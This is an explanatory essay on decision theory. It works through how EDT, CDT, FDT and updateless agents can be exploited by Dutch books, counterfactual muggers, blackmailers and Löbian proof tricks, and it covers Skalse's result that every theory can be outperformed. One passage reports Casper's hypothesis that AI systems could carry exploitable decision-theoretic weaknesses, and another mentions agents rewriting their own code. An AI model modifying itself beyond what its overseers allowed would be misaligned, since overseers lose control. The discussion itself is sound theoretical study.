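In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, EDT long looked like the safe choice for halfers. Hitchcock's bookie sells Beauty a Sunday bet on tails, then offers her a bet on heads each time she wakes. The heads bet wins her 10 on heads and loses her 10 on tails. A CDT halfer accepts it and loses 5 overall however the coin landed. An EDT halfer declines it because she reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts on every waking, and so would lose 20 on tails. The philosopher Rachael Briggs later proved that EDT halfers and CDT thirders are both immune to Dutch books in puzzles of this kind. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of the halfer position, also answers Hitchcock by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for the problem.

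Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) drops that assumption and finds a way to take money from EDT agents whether they are halfers or thirders.

In his version, researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and erase her memory in between. They toss two fair coins to decide the colour of her room. Coin 1 makes Monday's room white or black. Coin 2 has a side marked "grey" and a side marked "opposite", and makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Beauty knows all of this. The bookie offers her two kinds of bet:

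- On Sunday, a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if coin 2 lands grey.
- Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if coin 2 lands opposite.

The Sunday bet is a good one. It has an even chance of paying 42, so its expected value is 21, and followers of both theories buy it.

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. It may be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders should agree that these are equally likely, because in each case she wakes exactly once in a white room. So the chance that coin 2 landed opposite is 2/3. The CDT agent values the second bet at 2/3 × 33 − 24 = −2 and refuses it.

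The EDT agent notices that the white and black rooms put her in exactly matching situations. If she accepts in one, she almost certainly accepts in the other. Should coin 2 have landed opposite, she therefore makes the bet twice and gains 9 each time, and otherwise she makes it once and loses 24. That comes to 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4, so she accepts, and she is now sure to lose:

| | Coin 2 lands grey | Coin 2 lands opposite |
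|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Conitzer explains the mistake as a biased sample. When Beauty is in the white room, she counts the gains that the same choice would bring her in the black room. But she leaves out the one case in which accepting in a black room loses her money, a black room on Monday followed by a grey one, because being in a white room rules that case out. Judged on Sunday, always accepting the second bet has an expected value of 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3.

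She could avoid being exploited by giving "opposite" a probability of only one half, since the bet would then look as bad on waking as it did on Sunday. One way to get that figure is to exclude wakings in the grey room from the wakings she might be having. Conitzer finds this hard to justify without mentioning the bets, and a person's beliefs about a coin shouldn't depend on which bets are offered. She could also deny that her choice in the white room is evidence about her choice in the black one, but EDT agents rely on that kind of inference when they cooperate with their twins.

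The bookie earns 2 every time. He needs no skill at prediction and knows nothing that Beauty doesn't. She could have refused every bet and lost nothing. This makes the example a clearer case against EDT than the termite letter, though it is harder to set up. Casper notes that putting an AI system in Beauty's position honestly would mean starting it up and shutting it down several times.

### When the agent can see the boxes

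In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Oesterheld and Conitzer trace to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because her choice gives her no further evidence about whether the money is there. She also takes both if she sees an empty box. The predictor expects this and usually leaves her only the $1,000.

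The predictor makes no profit from an EDT agent, who leaves $1,000 better off than she came, but somebody else could profit by selling her a blindfold. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she expects $990,000 when the boxes are opaque and $11,000 when they are transparent. Before the prediction, she would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold, provided the predictor knew she would be wearing it. The purchase leaves her better off, so it isn't a voluntary loss. But an FDT agent would keep that money, because she takes only one box even when she can see what is in both. Yudkowsky and Soares count it among FDT's advantages that its followers never pay to avoid information and don't need to bind themselves in advance.

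Demski and Garrabrant point out that a powerful predictor can control an agent by choosing what to tell her, as long as he can foresee how she will respond to each message. The letter and the visible million both work this way. But the agent chooses how she responds to messages, and this affects which ones a predictor can send. If she would always do the opposite of what a predictor said she would do, no accurate predictor could tell her his prediction. An EDT agent takes each message as given when it arrives, and so gives up the chance to influence which messages she gets.

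An updateless agent chooses one policy for all the situations she might face. She refuses to pay for the letter, takes one box when she sees the million, and turns down the bet in the white room because accepting it was a bad policy as judged on Sunday. Choosing this way also makes her vulnerable to a different kind of request.

### Paying for a coin toss that went the other way

In a counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tells an agent that he has just tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay him $100 on tails. It landed tails, so he asks her for $100.

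Followers of CDT and EDT refuse, as the coin has landed and the money would buy them nothing. The updateless agent asks which policy looked best before the toss. Paying on tails is worth

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

and refusing is worth nothing, so she pays.

If the story is true, nobody is exploiting her, because the predictor loses $4,950 on average to each agent who would pay. She could have kept her $100 on tails without penalty, but agents who do that never get the $10,000 on heads.

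A liar can tell the same story without tossing a coin. He says that it landed tails and asks for $100, just as an honest predictor does when it really has landed tails. The value of paying therefore depends on the fraction f of people asking who would have paid out on heads. For every honest request, there was an equally likely toss that would have brought the agent $10,000, so the policy of paying is worth f × $10,000 − $100 per request. It breaks even when f is 1 in 100. If only 1 in 200 of those asking is honest, the agent loses an average of $50 per request.

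An updateless agent who knows that almost all storytellers are liars will refuse them. But she chooses her policy using her prior, the probabilities she held before seeing any evidence, so she can be exploited if that prior is wrong. If she starts out believing that 5% of storytellers are honest, paying seems to be worth $400 per request. If they are in fact all liars, she loses $100 to each.

She may be able to stop making this mistake, because her policy can depend on what happens. For example, she could pay until twenty storytellers have asked for $100 and none has given anyone $10,000. If the storytellers were honest, about half the tosses should have led to a $10,000 payment. But a liar can choose a story that such a record can't test, such as that the coin was tossed only once, long ago, and will never be tossed again. Nothing she observes later will then show her that he lied, so her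 starting probabilities determine whether she pays. She is therefore worse off than an EDT customer who underestimates the box seller, because that customer finds his boxes empty and eventually stops buying.

The liar can also choose how large a prize to claim. If he says that heads would have brought her $1,000,000, she should pay even if she thinks there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that he is honest. Her prior protects her only if the probability that he is honest falls at least in proportion to the prize he claims.

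Demski and Garrabrant raise a more general difficulty. Updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation she might meet, but a real agent has to think of new possibilities along the way. When she hears a story she had never considered, she has no earlier judgement to consult, so she has to estimate how much weight she would have given it. The person telling her the story benefits if that estimate is high.

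An agent with no prior is no safer. Casper describes an agent who dislikes assigning probabilities without data. She holds one of two envelopes, and knows that each contains at least $8 and that one contains twice as much as the other. She reasons that if hers holds X, the other is equally likely to hold 2X or X/2, for an average of 1.25X. She therefore expects to gain at least $2 by switching, and pays $1 to do so. The same reasoning then persuades her to pay another $1 to switch back to the envelope she could have kept for free, and the exploiter can repeat this for as long as she reasons this way.

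### Schwarz's cases against FDT

FDT agents who choose among policies also pay the mugger. A smaller version of the problem came up in the comments on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*. Fred walks Alice's dog for an agreed $20, and she pays him. Later she asks for $9 back. She can't take it or hurt him, but she persuades him that she had just been reading about FDT when she paid him, and had worked out that he would return the $9 if he followed FDT. She also convinces him that this pleased her so much that she gave him the full $20, and that otherwise she would have cheated him and paid only $10.

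If Fred follows FDT and believes Alice, he hands over the $9, because returning the money leaves him with $11, while being someone who wouldn't return it would have left him with $10. He ends up with $1 more than a follower of CDT would have if Alice is telling the truth, but loses $9 of his wages if she made the story up, so he should pay only if he is more than 90% sure she is honest. That threshold is far higher than the mugger's 1% because Alice claims to have done him a much smaller favour.

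Two of Schwarz's own cases are harder to call exploitation. In one, a man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became known, and a blackmailer demands $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the man is certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT tells him to refuse, since people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because the man *is* being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove it from premises that both sides accept.

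A reader defending FDT replied in 2022 that the theory recommends paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer sometimes threatens people regardless of what they would do. For example, if the demand is $1, ruin costs $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens refusers only by mistake, then refusing is the better policy only if he makes that mistake less than about once in 100,000 cases. Schwarz answered, correctly, that FDT still says to refuse if the blackmailer is reliable enough. But the reliability required is so high that ordinary intuitions about blackmail, which come from dealing with fallible people, may not be much of a guide.

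Another defender argued in a comment that the victim can't assume he himself is real. He might be the imagined version of himself that the blackmailer is using to make the prediction, and if he would refuse, he probably is. Schwarz replied that he is certain he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. In any case, nobody gains from the refusal, since the blackmailer doesn't get his dollar and the victim is ruined when he could have lost only $1.

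In the other case, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. So a man who follows FDT has children, and his life is much worse than that of a man who follows CDT and doesn't have them.

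One defender of FDT replied that the comparison is unfair because the two men face different problems, since the CDT agent has a good life if he doesn't have children, while the FDT agent would never have existed. Another said that the father's existence didn't depend on his choice in the way the son's does, so the father would have chosen not to have children and the story contradicts itself. Schwarz answered that the son only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and he can have that reason even if the belief is false. He asked to see FDT properly applied to the case. Nobody in that discussion produced a full calculation, which seems to require a general method for deciding what depends on the output of a decision procedure. Procreation counts against FDT as a theory of rational choice because the son could have avoided the loss by staying childless, but it doesn't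 show how to make money from FDT's followers, because no other agent profits.

### Agents who prove things about themselves

Schwarz also objects that FDT requires agents to suppose something mathematically impossible. If a procedure outputs one answer, supposing that it outputs another is like supposing that 2 + 2 is 5, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. This can lead to losses for an agent that makes decisions by proving theorems about itself.

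Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise the $10. Given enough time to search, the program takes the $5, even though this procedure looks foolproof.

The reason is Löb's theorem. If a logical system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Let the statement be "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the program found a proof of this, it would take the $5 and get $5, which would make the first half true. It would not take the $10, so the second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. A proof would therefore make the statement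 true, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5, so the claim about the $10 is never tested.

Casper adds that the agent doesn't have to find the proof itself. If it acts on any valid proof about what it will do, an adversary can give it such a proof for whichever action he likes. The adversary could get the agent to leave him the $10, even though it was free to take the bill.

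The known remedy is to build an agent that will act against a proof about its own behaviour. Casper argues that this can expose it to another trick. The agent wants to cross a river. It can swim, which is worth 0, or take a bridge, which is worth 1. A troll under the bridge can read the agent's mind, and will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses without believing that crossing is worthwhile. Suppose the agent had a proof that the bridge will blow up if it crosses. It only crosses when it expects to gain, so if it crossed anyway, its logic would have to be faulty. It would then be crossing for a bad reason, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Once again, a proof would make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it, and it swims.

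It does so even if the explosion would mean a loss of only 0.0001 and it had originally put the chance of one at 1 in 10,000. A troll who wants the bridge to himself never has to carry out his threat. The agent loses nothing it already had, but it gives up a crossing that would have been safe if it had trusted its original estimate. To avoid this, Demski has proposed letting the agent's view of what would happen if it crossed differ from what it would conclude on learning that it had crossed.

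Casper calls weaknesses like these "Achilles heels". They cause predictable bad decisions in rare situations that an adversary can arrange, and do little or no harm the rest of the time. He hypothesizes that even a superintelligent AI system could have them, because a system can do very well at ordinary tasks without ever meeting the situation in which it fails. His list also includes EDT, CDT and some beliefs about Sleeping Beauty. He excludes bad priors in general because they would cause trouble in everyday situations too. That seems right for a prior that is wrong about many things, but a prior that is wrong only about strangers' claims about past coin tosses might go unnoticed for a long time.

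The argument is theoretical, and the proof-based cases concern idealised agents that search for proofs before acting. Casper doubts that these weaknesses would always last, because a system that understood decision theory might recognise its own flaw and correct it, or build a successor without it. In his example, an EDT agent who can rewrite her own code before facing the smoking lesion problem would switch to CDT. If she switched without considering which other agents she might meet, she would stop paying for letters about termites but start buying boxes.

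## Why no decision theory does best in every environment

An EDT agent who rewrites herself as a CDT agent trades one weakness for another. Every decision theory seems to have some weakness, at least if earning less than somebody else counts as one. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a recipe for constructing, for any theory, a problem in which followers of some rival theory end up richer.

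Suppose defenders of a decision theory X claim that its followers do at least as well as anyone else in every fair problem. An agent must take exactly one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it and nothing if X permits it. The agent knows all of this.

Skalse assumes that the problem is fair, and that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. A theory that permits only ratifiable acts fails the second assumption, since it leaves the box seller's customer with nothing he may do, but refined versions of it pass. That leaves three cases:

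| What X permits | In the opaque box | Follower of X gets | Follower of a rival theory gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the first two cases, the rival theory can reverse X's recommendation, and its followers earn $1,000 more. In the third, the rival theory requires taking the transparent box. A follower of X can match them by doing the same, but X also permits taking the empty box, so following X doesn't guarantee the $1,000.

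A defender could patch X by adding "in this problem, take the transparent box". The patched theory is a new theory, though, and someone can build a new pair of boxes around it. (Skalse has the agent in this case taking the opaque box and finding $2,000 in it, but under his own rule a box that X permits her to take is empty.)

The rival theory need not be good in general. It could be a copy of X that differs only in this one problem, and it too will do worse than another theory in some problem.

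EDT and FDT both fall under the first case. An EDT agent who knows she follows EDT treats taking the opaque box as proof that EDT permits it, which would mean that the box is empty. An FDT agent supposes that her procedure outputs "opaque" and also concludes that the box would be empty. Both take the $1,000 and leave the $2,000 that a CDT agent facing the same boxes would take.

CDT's advice in the problem built for it depends on the probability the agent assigns to the opaque box being full. If that probability is above one half, CDT recommends taking the box, so it is empty, and if it is below one half, CDT recommends leaving the box, so it is full. Skalse allows for theories like this by letting the builder take the agent's prior into account.

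### How this differs from paying people for their theory

It is easy to make a decision theory lose by rewarding people who don't follow it. A commenter on the 2012 LessWrong post *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagines Alphabetic Decision Theory, under which an agent writes a description of each option and takes whichever comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do best if a powerful being gave them $1,000 and tortured everyone else for a year.

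In Skalse's problem, by contrast, the builder of the boxes doesn't need to know which theory the agent follows, and two agents who take the same box get the same amount. The problem is also winnable, since the follower of X had a better option, which other agents take. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Skalse when they mention problems that reward agents simply for using a particular theory, but that description fits the alphabetic example better.

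The usual causalist reply to Newcomb's problem doesn't work in Skalse's problem either, because the follower of X and her rival choose between the same two boxes with the same contents. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists say that one-boxers get rich because they have better options. The one-boxer chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and the two-boxer between nothing and $1,000.

Skalse's builder only has to calculate what X permits, which must be possible if anyone can follow X. The builder therefore doesn't have to predict people, which a causalist might doubt anyone could do well enough to set up Newcomb's problem.

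He does have to calculate what X permits in a problem that refers to X, which looks circular. But one can prove a version of the result in formal logic for agents who choose by searching for proofs about what their actions lead to. For each of these problems, one can write a finite list of true statements that would let an updateless agent get the best possible outcome. The list only has to state what each action leads to, so she failed because she couldn't work out the payoffs. However, an agent who takes these statements for granted is in effect following a different theory, and someone can build another such problem for that theory.

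### Earlier problems of the same kind

*Problematic Problems for TDT* describes two problems aimed at timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT. In one, a predictor who always tells the truth announces that he has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if she took both. The other box holds $1,000, as usual.

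A TDT agent knows that her choice will match the simulated agent's, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent took one box, then take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If the visible prize were just under $1,000,000, the other agent would get nearly twice as much as the TDT agent.

In the other problem, the agent may take one of ten boxes. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent many times and put $1,000,000 in the box she was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box in a tie. The TDT agent does best by picking at random. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes into box 1, and she has a 10% chance of finding it. Anyone else can take box 1 and win for certain. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance would fall to 0.1%.

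In the first problem, the TDT agent can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulated one, while agents who don't follow TDT know that they are real. One commenter therefore suggested a variant called TDT-prime, which differs from TDT only in an irrelevant detail of its code. An agent running TDT-prime could tell that the simulation wasn't of her, and so take both boxes. Another participant pointed out that agents who distinguish themselves from each other this easily might also stop cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and that a predictor could simulate TDT-prime instead.

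A further version makes the two agents' positions more alike. The predictor tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, without revealing which. Whether simulated or real, CDT agents take both boxes and TDT agents take one. A real CDT agent therefore averages $501,000, while a real TDT agent averages $500,000. If TDT agents also took both boxes, both real agents would get only $1,000.

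The CDT agent comes out $1,000 ahead of her rival, but her theory cost her $499,000, because she would have received $1,000,000 however the coin landed if CDT had recommended taking one box. An agent can therefore earn more than all the others and still do badly, which is a reason not to read too much into the rankings in any of these problems.

*Problematic Problems for TDT* also raises the possibility that a TDT agent who expected such problems would want to turn herself into a CDT agent. That would be awkward, because TDT agents aren't supposed to need to rewrite themselves. But in the first problem, the simulated agent would have the same reason to switch. If the simulated agent switched, she would take both boxes, and the real agent would find the opaque box empty.

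### What would make a problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can outperform all others in every setting. They say only that FDT appears superior in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem at hand. This excludes problems that pay people for following a particular theory. It also excludes problems where a mind reader gives someone $1,000,000 now because she would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor considers only which boxes the agent will take, not why.

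*Problematic Problems for TDT* uses almost the same test. The reward must depend on the agent's actual choice, not on how she reached it or what she would choose elsewhere. The post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes a standard set of fair problems in which predictors can simulate the agent's actions but have no information about her decision theory. The agent also knows the whole setup in advance, including which simulations she might be in, so she can have a well-calibrated prior.

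Skalse's boxes seem to pass all these tests. The agent knows the rules, only her action affects what she gets, and the builder needs no information about her theory. If the problem is fair, then no theory, including FDT, matches or outperforms every rival in every fair problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares noticed a similar difficulty. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while agents who follow CDT or EDT might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game intuitively unfair to Fiona, and suggest comparing her result with that of Carl, their CDT agent, in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself to win. But they don't know a principled way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

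Skalse's boxes are fairly simple to convert. Each agent would face an opaque box whose contents depend on her own theory. The $2,000 would be there only for agents whose theory forbids them to take it, so nobody could get more than $1,000. EDT and FDT agents would get the full $1,000, so nobody outperforms them on this comparison.

However, this excludes some ordinary situations. A teacher might write a test to catch out students who rely on the most popular textbook. Students who used another book will get better marks, and it would be odd to say they took a different test. Such a test may be weak evidence of which book is better overall, but a student who expects to take it has a good reason to use a less popular one.

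### Whether the two agents face the same problem

Skalse considers another way to defend X, which is to deny that the follower of X and her rival face the same problem. He distinguishes three senses in which two decision situations can be the same:

- They are physically equivalent if they have the same possible states and actions, and the same actions have the same consequences with the same value.
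- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing.
- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents give every proposition the same probability when they choose.

The two agents' situations are physically and experientially equivalent, but if each agent knows which theory they follow, the situations aren't epistemically equivalent. The follower of X thinks that if she takes the opaque box, it is empty, while her rival doesn't think that about his own choice. If two agents face the same problem only when their situations are epistemically equivalent, then these agents face different problems, and the rival hasn't outperformed X on the same problem.

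This answer is consistent, but it weakens the usual argument for one-boxing. Suppose a CDT agent and an EDT agent both face Newcomb's problem and know which theories they follow. Each can predict her own choice and infer what is in the opaque box. The CDT agent expects it to be empty and the EDT agent expects it to be full, so by the same standard they face different problems. The EDT agent's million therefore doesn't show that she chose better. They could face the same problem only if they couldn't predict their own choices. A defender of FDT who answers Skalse's argument this way gives up much of the case against CDT.

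The remaining response is that the follower of X chose rightly and merely earned less. She can't blame bad luck, because what she knows logically settles what is in the box. Her case therefore differs from the common one in which someone chooses well but does badly by chance, for example by declining a lottery ticket that turns out to win.

She can say instead that X recommended the better box for its followers, who get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and nothing if it recommends the opaque one. That seems right, but her rival took the opaque box, got $2,000, and presumably didn't make a mistake either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory a person already follows. Skalse finds this hard to make sense of, and suspects it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

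Schwarz can use this response consistently, because he separates choosing rationally from getting rich in *On Functional Decision Theory*. It is harder for Yudkowsky and Soares to use. They argue that every theory has its own way of imagining what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, and so its own notion of when one act is better than another whatever the circumstances. They see no neutral way to choose between these notions, so they prefer to compare what agents actually earn. When an FDT agent earns less than her rival, they therefore can't simply reply that she reasoned correctly.

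### Being outperformed without being exploited

An agent facing Skalse's problem can't lose money, because the worst result is an empty box. The builder gives away up to $2,000.

The builder can't recover the money by charging for entry if the agent foresees what she will get. A follower of X who expects to leave with $1,000 will pay at most $1,000, so the builder breaks even at best. If she expects to take an empty box, she won't pay anything. For the same reason, a two-boxer who is charged to face Newcomb's problem won't pay more than she expects to get from it.

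Suppose instead that the builder charges $1,500 for either box and lets the agent leave without buying. The transparent box is now a bad deal for everyone. If X forbids buying the opaque box, that box holds $2,000, and a rival can make $500 by buying it. The follower of X leaves without buying, so she earns $500 less than her rival but loses nothing to the builder.

A CDT agent who thought the opaque box was more than 75% likely to be full would buy it and lose $1,500, but CDT doesn't require her to think so. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the seller offers two opaque boxes, so at least one looks worth buying whatever the customer believes.

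Oesterheld and Conitzer make the same distinction. They say that rewarding people for using another theory does not provide a general way to make an agent lose money when she could have walked away for free. *Problematic Problems for TDT* ends with the question of whether an agent is more likely to face Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma than problems built against her theory. Ordinary business between agents who can predict each other might well resemble a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who sets up Skalse's boxes loses money, so they would need another motive, such as wanting followers of X to fall behind.

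### A limited guarantee

Every theory can be outperformed, but under certain conditions an agent can avoid voluntary losses. The derivation below is mine and extends Oesterheld and Conitzer's observation that a buyer who compares whole plans never pays the opt-out fee.

Suppose an agent chooses her policy in advance and then carries it out. Let s stand for a way things might turn out, including what other agents have predicted and done. The value of a policy π is

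V(π) = Σ P(s | π) × U(π and s)

where P(s | π) is the probability of s if she follows π. Let R be the policy of refusing every offer, and make two assumptions:

- Refusing costs nothing, so V(R) = 0.
- The agent's prior is accurate, so for every policy, V is what she would really earn on average by following it.

She chooses the policy π* with the highest value. R is one of the policies available to her, so

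V(π*) ≥ V(R) = 0

Because her prior is accurate, this is also her real average result, and she can't expect to lose money. No one can make her a set of offers that guarantees a loss either, since that would also be a loss on average. For instance, Conitzer's bookie gets nothing from her, because accepting all his bets is worth −2 and refusing them is worth 0.

The guarantee holds even if she can't foresee every offer, because her policy can be to refuse any offer she hadn't thought of, which costs nothing under the first assumption. She can still lose money, though. For example, an agent who pays an honest counterfactual mugger is $100 poorer when the coin lands tails.

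An agent's probabilities have to take into account how other agents respond to her policy. Policy-CDT fails to do this. The box buyer assigns the same probabilities to the seller's predictions whichever plan he considers, so he overestimates the value of plans in which he buys a box.

Several theories can meet these conditions. Updateless agents do so by design, as do FDT agents who choose among policies. An EDT agent can if she binds herself before she learns anything that would change her mind, and a CDT agent can if she binds herself before anyone has examined her. Someone who refuses every offer is also safe, but she misses every good trade. A follower of X who faces Skalse's boxes can have the guarantee and still end up with less money than her rival.

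### How threats and false priors break it

Threats break the first assumption by making refusal costly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who holds information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program to publish it, and once she starts the program, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She doesn't want the information published, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

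If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, she never contacts a victim who would refuse, so refusing costs nothing. But if she has a 0.0009 probability of mistaking a refuser for someone who would pay, refusing costs $900 on average. Paying costs $1,000, because she always blackmails people who pay. Refusing is therefore the best policy, but it still has a negative expected value.

At an error rate above 0.1%, refusing costs more on average than paying, so an FDT agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares say she would pay at a rate of 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they probably meant 0.11%.) The blackmailer gets $1,000 from an agent who has accurate beliefs and chose the best policy available to her.

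A weaker guarantee still holds. If refusing loses an agent c on average, then V(R) = −c, and the best policy is worth at least that much. With the termite letter, c is the $10,000 that termites cost on average, and the stranger who writes the letter can't add to it. But a blackmailer can raise c by carrying out threats more often against people who refuse, and an agent with an accurate prior will then be willing to pay her more.

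The second assumption fails if the agent's prior is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their agents only in situations that the agents' models describe accurately. This restriction is sensible for comparing theories, because an agent who thinks she is playing checkers when she is playing chess may play badly however well she makes decisions. But an exploiter has no reason to avoid situations that the agent's model gets wrong.

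How much she can lose depends on how wrong she is. Let h be the amount by which she overestimates the policy she chooses, and l the amount by which she underestimates refusing everything. Her real average result is then at least

V(R) − h − l

The updateless agent who trusted too many coin-toss muggers expected to gain $400 per request but lost $100, so h was $500 per request. Judging most offers almost correctly won't protect her, because an exploiter can look for the offer she misjudges most.

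Underestimating how well refusal would work can be harder to correct. Suppose a blackmailer never carries out his threats, but his victim is convinced he always does. Refusing would do her no harm, but she pays him every time. Since she never refuses, she never sees him back down. Her beliefs about what happens when she pays can be accurate and still give her no reason to stop.

An EDT agent can get stuck paying even without a false belief about the blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn (1977) with the point that an extreme prior can lead an EDT agent to do anything. If she is certain that she will pay, she gives refusing a probability of zero. She can't work out what to expect given something she considers impossible, so she never compares refusing with paying, and she pays as she was certain she would.

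## Threats and bargaining between agents who can foresee each other

Blackmail is a game with two moves. The blackmailer decides whether to make a demand, and if she does, her victim decides whether to pay. In the version in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a victim who refuses exposes the blackmailer, which also makes his own secret public, so refusing hurts them both. Suppose the payoffs are these:

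| | Victim would pay | Victim would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer makes the demand | Blackmailer +$10,000, victim −$10,000 | Blackmailer −$5,000, victim −$100,000 |
| Blackmailer keeps quiet | $0 each | $0 each |

Once the demand has arrived, paying saves the victim $90,000. Under both CDT and EDT, he should pay, because nothing he does now can undo the demand. A blackmailer who foresees this makes $10,000 by asking. If she foresees that he would refuse, she expects asking to cost her $5,000, so she leaves him alone and he never has to take the loss that refusing would bring.

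The victim can deter the threatener without always refusing. If he would pay with probability p, she expects to gain p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $5,000 from making the demand, which is positive only when p is above one third. If she knows his odds, paying slightly less than a third of the time therefore deters her as well as never paying. If she makes the demand anyway, he loses about $70,000 on average, instead of the $100,000 he would lose by always refusing. In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Mikhail Samin recommends randomising like this, and refusing outright when the victim knows nothing about the other side's payoffs.

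A victim who always pays loses $10,000 per demand and one who always refuses loses $100,000, so refusing is the better policy only if it makes demands less than a tenth as frequent. It should do so if blackmailers usually foresee a refusal and therefore don't make the demand. But a blackmailer who can't tell payers from refusers makes the same demands of both, and so does one who has already set up a program that sends the demand to everyone, even if she knows who will refuse. Against either blackmailer, a refuser loses ten times as much as a payer.

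Some demands only look like threats. One commenter on Samin's post gives the example of a lender who will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. Repossession is in the lender's interest once the payments stop, so he will do it whether or not he foresaw the refusal, and an owner who ignores him on principle will lose her house.

Another commenter points out that a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder, which gives blackmailers a reason to make themselves look like boulders. They could also send a representative who has no authority to negotiate, as companies do with some customer service staff. Samin answers that the driver should swerve if the boulder just fell, but not if somebody rolled it because they expected drivers to swerve. That seems right in principle, but it requires the driver to know where the boulder came from.

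An agent who follows CDT rather than FDT can also refuse blackmail. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent with a strong sense of pride may prefer ruining both himself and the blackmailer to submitting. CDT then recommends refusing, and blackmailers who know him will leave him alone, although he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Dividing ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives two people $10 to divide. The proposer offers a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. The game resembles any sale with one buyer and one seller, such as the sale of a used car worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only person in town who wants it.

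*Ultimatum Game*, an introduction from the standpoint of logical decision theory, works through the game in whole dollars. A CDT responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing. An EDT responder also accepts, because rejecting an offer she has already received can't be evidence of a better one. A proposer who foresees this offers $1 and keeps $9.

An updateless responder can reverse this outcome. If she will reject anything below $9, a causal proposer who foresees this can get at most $1, so he offers her $9. If they can divide the money to the cent, a responder who will reject anything below $9.99 leaves him one cent. This makes CDT look very easy to exploit. But the responder also takes a risk, because a proposer who hasn't foreseen her policy will offer less and she will get nothing.

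*Ultimatum Game* describes "precommitment warfare" between two updateless agents. Each wants to have fixed its policy before the other starts reasoning, but they can't both do so, and neither has an obvious way to go first. *Ultimatum Game* says that nobody has derived a solution from a plausible formal theory, but it gives an informal proposal by Yudkowsky.

Suppose the responder considers $5 each fair. If she accepted every lower offer, a proposer who foresaw this would offer her almost nothing. If she rejected every lower offer, two people with slightly different ideas of fairness would both go home with nothing. Yudkowsky suggests that she accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. When he demands d dollars for himself, with d above 5, she accepts with probability just under 5/d:

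| Proposer demands | She accepts (just under) | Proposer's average (just under) | Responder's average (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | exactly $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 5/6, or 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 5/8, or 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 5/9, or 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

A proposer who demands $8 averages slightly less than he would have got by offering half. An honest disagreement about what is fair loses the players little money, because a proposer who sincerely thinks $5.50 is his fair share still gets a deal about 91% of the time.

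The proposer can protect himself in the same way. If a responder insists on $9, he can offer it with at most 55% probability and otherwise offer something she will reject, so she averages at most $4.95.

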